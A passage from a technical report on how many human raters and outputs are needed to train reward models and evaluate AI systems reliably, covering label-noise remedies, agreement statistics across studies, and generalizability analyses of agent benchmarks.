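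The two sets of results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the judge can check the answer. Giving correct answers was an effective way to earn reward when the story was available, but without the story the reward model could not identify them. For long-horizon outputs, the amount of checking each rater does may therefore affect the trained system more than the number of raters. No experiment has yet varied checking time alone and measured the effect on the trained system.

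### Remedies and what they assume

Researchers have proposed several ways to train on unreliable labels. Each treats disagreement differently, and none removes a preference that all raters share.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss | An estimate of e | Every label is equally likely to be wrong |
| Majority vote | Several raters per pair | Raters err independently around one right verdict |
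| Soft labels | Several raters per pair | A split vote means the outputs are close |
| Predicted variance | Ratings of single outputs | Opinions of each output follow a normal distribution |
| Ordinal labels | A finer question | Raters use the steps of the scale similarly |
| Filtering | A guess at the share of bad labels | Similar outputs deserve similar scores |

The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues subtracts the expected effect of wrong labels. If L is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

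[(1 − e)·L − e·L′] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on error-free labels. The correction removes the distortion of the margins, but more labels are still needed. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels reversed, it raised the average reward from 0.88 to 0.99, the same as with clean labels. That is the most favourable case, because the errors were exactly as random as the method assumes. With real raters, the error rate e is higher for close pairs than for clear ones, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing its value by trial.

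Soft labels record the share of raters who preferred each output, which a majority vote discards. With three raters, however, that share is very uncertain. If 80% of experts prefer A, three chosen at random will all prefer A only 51% of the time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority votes on the benchmark RewardBench. Soft labels gave lower accuracy when the training data came from MultiPref (71.7% against 75.9%) and higher accuracy when it came from HelpSteer3 (79.4% against 77.7%).

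Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model can express a split vote only as a small margin. Two dull reports of equal quality and two reports that each have passionate supporters then look the same. A variance-predicting reward model gives each output a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A wins becomes

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

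Fang and colleagues resolve this by adding two questions about each output on its own, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. For example, if the thresholds for these two labels are at rewards of 0 and 1, a report that 84% of raters call acceptable and 16% call excellent has a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A report that 60% call acceptable and 40% call excellent has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2, so raters disagree about it roughly four times as much.

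With these extra labels, accuracy after training on MultiPref rose from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the extra labels came from other AI models, some much stronger than the reward model, so the gain may partly reflect those models' knowledge rather than the variance. If people answered the two questions instead, their leniency would matter again.

Ordinal labels ask how much better one output is, for example "slightly" or "significantly". After an hour of reading, this takes a few more seconds. Earlier methods assigned such answers fixed weights by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn from the data how large a difference in reward raters mean by each answer. The probability that the answer is at level k or below is

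1 / (1 + exp(−(ζ_k − (r_A − r_B))))

where ζ_k is the learned threshold for that level. Their best version beat all the hand-set methods, and the two other versions they tried, in seven of 12 comparisons across models, datasets and benchmarks. This is a modest advantage.

The method loses little accuracy when raters exaggerate or understate their preferences. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one level, accuracy hardly changed, because the thresholds moved with the labels. Accuracy also held up when they replaced a quarter of the labels with random answers, but this reversed only about 11% of the preferences, since three in seven random answers on a seven-level scale point the wrong way. The thresholds describe how people use the scale and can't correct what those people value.

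Filtering removes labels that look wrong. Pan and colleagues train on a chosen fraction of the data, leaving out examples whose labels conflict with those of similar texts. For long reports, this could remove the most valuable labels. If two reports are nearly identical but one contains a fatal miscalculation, an expert who notices it will give them very different scores, and the filter may discard those scores as noise.

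### A budget of 1,000 expert hours

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 hours of expert time, a comparison of two reports takes an hour, and e is 0.176. The developer could have one expert judge each pair, or have several experts judge each of a smaller number of pairs. The last column of the table is the number of usable pairs times (1 − 2e)², using the error rate of the combined label in place of e.

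| Design | Usable pairs | Error rate of the combined label | Equivalent number of error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per pair | 1,000 | 17.6% | 420 |
| Two experts, keeping only pairs on which they agree | 355 | 4.4% | 296 |
| Majority of three | 333 | 8.2% | 233 |
| Majority of five | 200 | 4.1% | 168 |

For training, single labels on new pairs are the best use of the money. Taking the majority of three labels more than halves the error rate, but the same budget then covers only a third as many pairs. Single labels have an even larger advantage if experts agree on 42% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. One expert per pair is then still worth 420 error-free labels, but a majority of three is worth only 140, because no panel can settle the even splits. At an error rate of e = 0.30, single labels are also ahead, worth 160 error-free labels compared with 108.

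These figures assume that reports are easy to generate and that the reward model can generalise from one pair to another. If only 200 pairs of reports exist, raters can only use extra hours to judge the same pairs again.

But single labels can't reveal their own error rate, so the developer would not know whether a reward model that matches 75% of them is mediocre or close to the limit. A more useful division of the 1,000 hours would be:

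- 700 hours for 700 training pairs with one expert each, worth about 294 error-free labels.
- 200 hours for 100 test pairs with two experts each. Their agreement would put e at roughly 0.14 to 0.21, give or take one standard error, and so show how high a perfect reward model could score.
- 100 hours for pairs in which one report is a padded copy of the other.

The padded pairs are the only part of this plan that can detect a shared preference. If 65 of 100 experts chose the padded copy, chance would be a poor explanation, because evenly split opinion with random errors would produce a majority at least that large only about 0.2% of the time. The developer could then subtract the value of padding from the reward, or rewrite the instructions to raters and test again. Similar pairs could test for a preference for a confident tone or irrelevant references, but each test detects only the bias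 it was designed for.

Even 1,000 labels are few for training a reward model. At an hour each, the 160,800 comparisons that Wu used would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. A developer could more realistically use expert comparisons of long outputs to adjust and test a reward model trained mostly on cheaper labels. A bias in those cheaper labels could then outweigh what the experts add, so the developer may do better to move some of the 700 training hours to more padded pairs and similar tests.

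## How many raters and how many outputs: the cases compared

When training a reward model on a fixed budget, it is usually best to collect one label on each of many different pairs. An evaluation may need several raters per output to give each output a trustworthy score, or many outputs to compare systems fairly. Planning either kind of evaluation requires an estimate of how well two raters agree.

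The table compares the main cases. The figure for code changes comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

| Study and object judged | Time or amount to read | Raters per output | Agreement or reliability | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy: recorded lessons | About an hour of video | 2 or more | 0.11 for teachers, about 0.42 for lessons | For teachers, uneven lessons; for lessons, raters' reactions and noise |
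| Patwardhan and colleagues: AI's or professional's deliverable | Over an hour | 3 | 71%, half credit for ties | Unknown, since only averages are public |
| Mazeika and colleagues: freelance projects, accept or reject | 11 minutes | 3 | 94% | Too few acceptances to tell |
| Hwang and colleagues: research reports | 45–50 minutes for three | 2 | 55%, identical verdicts only | Ties, similar systems and different priorities |
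| Lv and colleagues: pairs of strong research reports | Two reports | 3 | 71.4%, kappa 0.43 | Partly the topic |
| METR: merged code changes | About 17 lines | 1 | 68% accepted again | Unknown, with one reviewer per change |
| Jafari and colleagues: mental-health replies | One reply | 3 | ICC 0.09–0.30 | Strictness and clinical priorities |
| Guo and colleagues: diabetes advice | 73 or 211 words on average | 3 | ICC 0.27 | Reactions to single answers and noise |
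| Kiuchi and colleagues: counselling sessions | Ten exchanges | 8–10 | ICC 0.25 | Unclear |
| Li and colleagues: audiology consultations | One transcript | 2 | ICC 0.57 | Partly how much each rater favoured the AI |

None of these figures separates a rater's stable taste from the noise of a second reading.

### Which figures can be compared

The percentages are not directly comparable. Hwang and colleagues counted only identical verdicts as agreement. With half credit for ties, their 55% would be about 69%, close to GDPval's 71%. The Remote Labor Index's 94% comes mostly from agreement on hopeless work. The projects had already accepted every code change behind the 68% figure, so it doesn't measure agreement between two raters of ordinary work.

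Only some of the figures are corrected for chance. Lv and colleagues' row gives both corrected and uncorrected figures for the same verdicts. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a survey of how evaluations report rater agreement, lists a study by Ouyang and colleagues in which 40 contractors agreed 72–77% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, so a reader can't tell whether the contractors agreed better than Lv's experts. The survey's best example of good reporting has a kappa of 0.83, but its annotators were checking benchmark tasks for ambiguity, which is a narrower question than whether an agent did good work.

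Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. As with GDPval's deliverables, the limit for matching a single expert could be higher, up to about 83%, depending on how difficulty is distributed across pairs.

Some intraclass correlations (ICCs), including those for the mental-health replies, count differences in raters' strictness as error. A rater who chooses between two outputs is equally strict with both, so strictness can't affect the choice. This is probably one reason the psychiatrists seem to agree so much less than the experts who compared deliverables or reports. The ICC for all eight mental-health scales pooled is 0.269, higher than for six of the eight separately, probably because pooling counts differences between the scales as real differences.

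If differences in raters' strictness don't count as error, two experts' judgments correlate at similar levels, roughly 0.35 to 0.5, for the lessons, deliverables and research reports. Some of this similarity may be coincidence, since the outputs varied more in quality in some studies than in others.

### Raters needed for one reliable score

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters. Setting it equal to a target R and solving for k gives

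k = R/(1 − R) × (1 − r)/r

where r is the reliability of one rater. For a target of 0.8, this becomes

k = 4(1 − r)/r

At a reliability of 0.8, the typical error in an output's average score is half the typical difference between an output's true score and the mean (√(0.2/0.8) = 0.5). Reaching 0.6 takes about three eighths as many raters as reaching 0.8, and reaching 0.9 takes more than twice as many.

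| What experts judged | Reliability of one rater | Raters for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Audiology consultations | 0.57 | 3 |
| Recorded lessons, most main items | 0.42 | 6 |
| Diabetes advice, AI's and clinicians' answers together | 0.272 | 11 |
| Counselling sessions, overall quality | 0.25 | 12 |
| Diabetes advice, AI's answers only | 0.154 | 22 |
| Mental-health replies, boundaries | 0.087 | 42 |
| Diabetes advice, clinicians' answers only | 0.045 | 85 |

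The two lower rows for diabetes advice show why the figure of 11 clinicians should be read with caution. Eleven would be enough to rank a mixture of AI and human answers, largely because they would agree that the AI's were better, but ranking the AI's answers alone would take twice as many.

The number of raters needed also depends on the topic. For pairs of research reports, kappa ranged from 0.503 on law and regulation to 0.348 on the arts. If we use kappa in place of r, reports on law would need four experts and reports on the arts would need eight.

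*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) provides a practical check of the formula. The study asked crowdworkers to rate the creativity of drawings by AI agents and used a pilot to choose the number of raters. Individual raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, which by the formula means 12 raters are needed for a reliability of 0.80. The study used 12, and their average ratings had an ICC of 0.80. The exact match is partly luck, because alpha and the ICC treat differences in raters' strictness differently.

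Estimates of r are often too rough to determine how many raters are needed. Even with 360 replies, the confidence interval for the boundaries scale was 0.051 to 0.123, which means that anywhere from 29 to 75 psychiatrists could be needed. The number can also differ between AI systems. On the same scale, the psychiatrists' scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.92 points for GPT-5's replies and 0.76 for Grok-4's. A number of raters chosen from a pilot on one system may therefore be wrong for another.

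### When to change the question instead

Asking 42 psychiatrists to rate every reply would be impractical, and most of them would be needed only to average out differences in strictness. The psychiatrists' average scores and the two published coefficients imply that these differences make up roughly three quarters of the error on the boundaries scale. Without them, one psychiatrist's scores have a reliability of about 0.3, and about ten psychiatrists could rank the replies reliably if the same ten rated all of them. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores has a similar effect when raters see comparable sets of outputs.

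Ten psychiatrists would still not settle whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI, so the developer should ask about that separately.

A different rubric may greatly improve agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians used a rubric called VERA-MH to judge how chatbots handled simulated conversations about suicide risk. Their reliability was 0.77, although suicide was one of the topics on which Jafari's psychiatrists disagreed most. The rubric may not explain the difference, because the conversations, the raters and possibly the coefficient also differed. A fair test would have the same clinicians score the same conversations with both rubrics.

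Sometimes neither a larger panel nor a better rubric is worth paying for. With 85 clinicians, a developer might reliably rank the human answers about diabetes, but the differences between those answers could be too small to matter to any patient.

A small pilot can show which remedy to try. Two raters score about 30 outputs, then explain their largest disagreements to each other. If the disagreements mostly arose because one rater missed something, more raters or more reading time will help. If the raters understand each other's reasons but keep their scores, the question they are asked should change. For example, a rubric that raised r from 0.087 to 0.25 would cut the number of raters needed from 42 to 12.

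### Comparing systems instead of labelling outputs

PainterBench also ranked 14 AI models, which did not require 12 raters per drawing. Each model made 150 drawings, so most of the error in individual scores averaged out. With one rating per drawing, a twelfth as many, the standard error of a model's average score would have been only about 1.8 times as large. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender also trained an automated scorer, for which the extra ratings were more useful.

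Suppose that every system attempts the same T tasks and produces m outputs per task. Each output gets k ratings, and R raters share the work evenly, each scoring every system on the tasks they are assigned. The error variance of a system's average score is then

σ²(at)/T + σ²(run)/(T·m) + σ²(ar)/R + σ²(e)/(T·m·k)

- σ²(at) is the interaction between system and task. Some systems are better suited to some tasks.
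- σ²(run) is the variance between outputs when one system attempts the same task repeatedly.
- σ²(ar) is the interaction between system and rater, meaning a rater's liking for everything a system produces.
- σ²(e) is the rest of the rating error, including a rater's reaction to one particular output.

The difficulty of the tasks and the strictness of the raters cancel out.

Chance differences between runs can be large. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested 432 configurations of AI agents five times each, and about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

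Even so, a new task usually reduces error more than a second attempt at an old one. In the worked example for generalizability theory, the interaction between system and task had a variance of 0.15, which included luck because each system wrote only one report per task. If 0.07 of that is true interaction and 0.08 is luck, 100 tasks with one output each leave an error variance of 0.15/100 = 0.0015 from these two sources, while 50 tasks with two outputs each leave 0.07/50 + 0.08/100 = 0.0022. Repeated attempts make sense mainly when tasks are expensive to write, as they probably were for GDPval.

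### The best number of ratings per output

With one output per task, let S be σ²(at) + σ²(run), and let E be σ²(e). Each output costs c_o to produce, and each rating costs c_r. A budget of B per system pays for B/(c_o + k·c_r) outputs. Leaving aside the term for raters' liking of particular systems, which doesn't depend on k if R is fixed, the error variance is

(S + E/k)(c_o + k·c_r)/B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only S·c_r·k and E·c_o/k depend on k. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

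k = √(c_o/c_r × E/S)

More ratings per output are worthwhile when outputs are expensive to produce or raters are noisy, and fewer are better when outputs take a long time to read or differ a lot.

Suppose an expert charges $100 to read a report, and each report costs $20 to produce, including a share of the cost of writing the task. With S = 0.15 and E = 0.57, as in the earlier example, the best k is √(0.2 × 3.8) = 0.87, so each report should get one rating. The table shows what $12,000 per system buys with ten raters, if systems have a variance of 0.05 and σ²(ar) is 0.03.

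| Ratings per report | Reports per system | Reliability for comparing systems | Reliability of one report's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 54 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 37 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 23 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 14 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Rating each report twice instead of once makes comparisons between systems only very slightly less reliable, and it raises the reliability of each report's score by half. A second rating is therefore reasonable for someone who needs both the comparisons and the individual scores, and at least some reports must be rated twice to estimate E. Eight ratings per report are a poor choice unless the individual scores matter most.

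If producing an output costs nine times as much as reading it, for instance because a professional has to build the task from scratch, the best k changes to √(9 × 3.8), or about six.

### A few raters who judge everything

In the earlier example, the reliability for comparing systems could not exceed 0.63 when one rater scored every task, however many tasks there were. With R raters, the limit is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.03/R), which is 0.83 for three raters and 0.98 for 30.

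The next table divides 300 readings per system in four ways.

| Tasks | Ratings per output | Raters | Error variance | Reliability for comparing systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3, who read everything | 0.0134 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 1 | 3, with 100 tasks each | 0.0124 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 3 | 30, with 10 tasks each | 0.0044 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 1 | 30, with 10 tasks each | 0.0034 | 0.94 |

Replacing three raters with 30 removes at least about two thirds of the error for the same amount of reading, while tripling the number of tasks hardly helps. Recruiting and training 30 experts costs more, however, and the gain depends on σ²(ar), which few studies have measured.

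Stanford AIMS Lab gives a similar formula for a design in which every rater scores every output. In that design, the number of ratings per output equals the number of raters, so the formula doesn't cover cases where a developer raises one and keeps the other fixed.

Balanced assignment keeps differences in rater strictness from adding to the error. If each system instead had its own three raters, the strictness variance of 0.10 from the earlier example would add 0.10/3 = 0.033 to each system's error variance. The reliability in the first row would then fall from 0.79 to about 0.52.

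*DRBench Pro* (2026) has a balanced design. Six research agents each wrote one report on each of 12 questions, and ten annotators with doctoral-level expertise shared the scoring. The same three annotators scored all six reports on a given question, so differences in their strictness cancelled out when the agents were compared. If the annotators had similar workloads, the error from annotators favoring particular agents was nearly as small as if all ten had scored every report.

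Reading six long reports per question may be too much for one person. Each rater can instead read three of the six, as Hwang and colleagues had them do. Ten different sets of three can include each of the 15 pairs of systems exactly twice, so the same number of raters read both reports in every pair.

### Many items with one rating, or fewer items with many

The formula for k favours one or two ratings per output when reading is expensive. But in two earlier papers from 2026, researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology recommended more than ten ratings per item. They found that adding ratings per item often improved the reliability of model comparisons more than adding items did.

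Those papers treated the ratings of different items as independent, although in practice the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using three collections of short texts whose raters had permanent identifiers. One of these was DICES, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations.

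The experiment was meant to find how many ratings a test needs to detect that one model is better than another. It resampled items and raters from each collection to create three sets of responses: a human reference, model A and model B. Model A's responses came from the same population as the reference, so it imitated people perfectly. Model B, the worse model, drew from that population too, but the simulation randomly altered a share of its responses.

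| Collection and measure, with 30% of B's responses altered | Ratings needed | Best number per item |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy of the majority verdict | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES, difference between the shares of each answer | 1,000 | 100 |
| Online comments, accuracy of the majority verdict | 2,500 | 1 |
| Online comments, difference between the shares of each answer | 1,000 | 20 |

All four rows account for the same people rating more than once. When the simulation left this out for the online comments, 500 ratings seemed enough for either measure. Treating every rating as if it came from a new person can make a study look several times larger than it is.

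The choice of measure explains much of the preference for many raters. Comparing the shares of raters who give each answer tests whether a model reproduces the split of opinion on each item, and a single rating can't show a split. Suppose 70% of people call a conversation unsafe. If the reference and a perfect model each supply one answer, they will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With 100 answers from each, their shares will typically differ by only about 0.05, so a real difference between the model and people is easier to see.

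A majority verdict discards the share of raters who gave each answer. If 90% of people call a conversation unsafe, replacing 30% of the answers with coin flips lowers that share to 78%. Comparing shares can detect the drop, but the majority verdict stays the same. Extra raters are of little use when only the majority verdict is used, and for the online comments one rating per item was best.

Two features of the simulation also favour many raters. First, every rater in the DICES rows judges every conversation, so "one rating per item" would mean one person rating everything. Some of the apparent benefit of more ratings per item therefore comes from having more people, which a developer can get by rotating raters. Second, Model B is equally noisy on all items, whereas real systems do well on some tasks and badly on others. Under the simulation's conditions, ten conversations with 100 raters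 each can be enough to tell A from B.

For research reports, ten tasks would rarely be enough, even with many raters. If 100 experts spent 1,000 hours per system reading its reports on the same ten questions, they would learn almost exactly what people think of those ten reports. With the variances from the worked example, however, the interaction between system and task would still leave an error variance of 0.15/10 = 0.015, which limits the reliability for comparing systems to 0.77. It would be better for the experts to read reports on different questions, unless the purpose is to find out how opinions of particular reports vary.

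### Generalizability studies of agent benchmarks

Varied tasks also matter in benchmarks that need no human raters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to more than 30,000 attempts by AI agents at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Each attempt was scored automatically as a success or a failure. The detailed analysis covers nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, on topics such as programming, web browsing and customer service.

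An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Reliability depended heavily on whether the benchmark was meant to rank complete agents or the underlying models. It ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models, where the ranking should also hold with other scaffolds.

Even for complete agents, high reliability comes from averaging over many tasks. Each of the nine benchmarks has at least 33 tasks, so on the benchmark with a reliability of 0.935, a single task would have a reliability of at most about 0.30. Together, chance and agents' uneven success across tasks therefore account for more than twice as much variance there as overall differences between agents. The study can't separate uneven success from chance, because few agents attempted the same task twice.

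Adding tasks did little to make the ranking of models more reliable. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise its reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Most of these benchmarks used only two scaffolds, which limits the reliability of a ranking of models just as having only a few permanent raters limits the reliability of a ranking of systems.

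Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree about which models are better. This reliability ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Reaching 0.8 on Online-Mind2Web would take about 23 scaffolds, by the same formula used for raters. But two scaffolds are too few to estimate how much scaffolds differ. The 95% interval for the 0.151 runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the number needed could be three or several hundred.

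Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, rather than using only one, would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests costs more than $47,000, while about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. These reliabilities are projected from the estimated variances and assume that further benchmarks would resemble the nine.

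The study's estimates of model ability agreed more closely with rankings on four other benchmarks than a plain average of scores did (average Kendall's tau of 0.79 versus 0.46), which gives the approach some support. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

Using human raters would add the two rater terms to the errors from tasks and scaffolds. Testing several scaffolds would also multiply the reading, since experts would have to judge each model's reports from each scaffold. A customer choosing between finished research assistants doesn't need to test several scaffolds, because the scaffold is part of the product, and can spend the money on more questions and raters instead.
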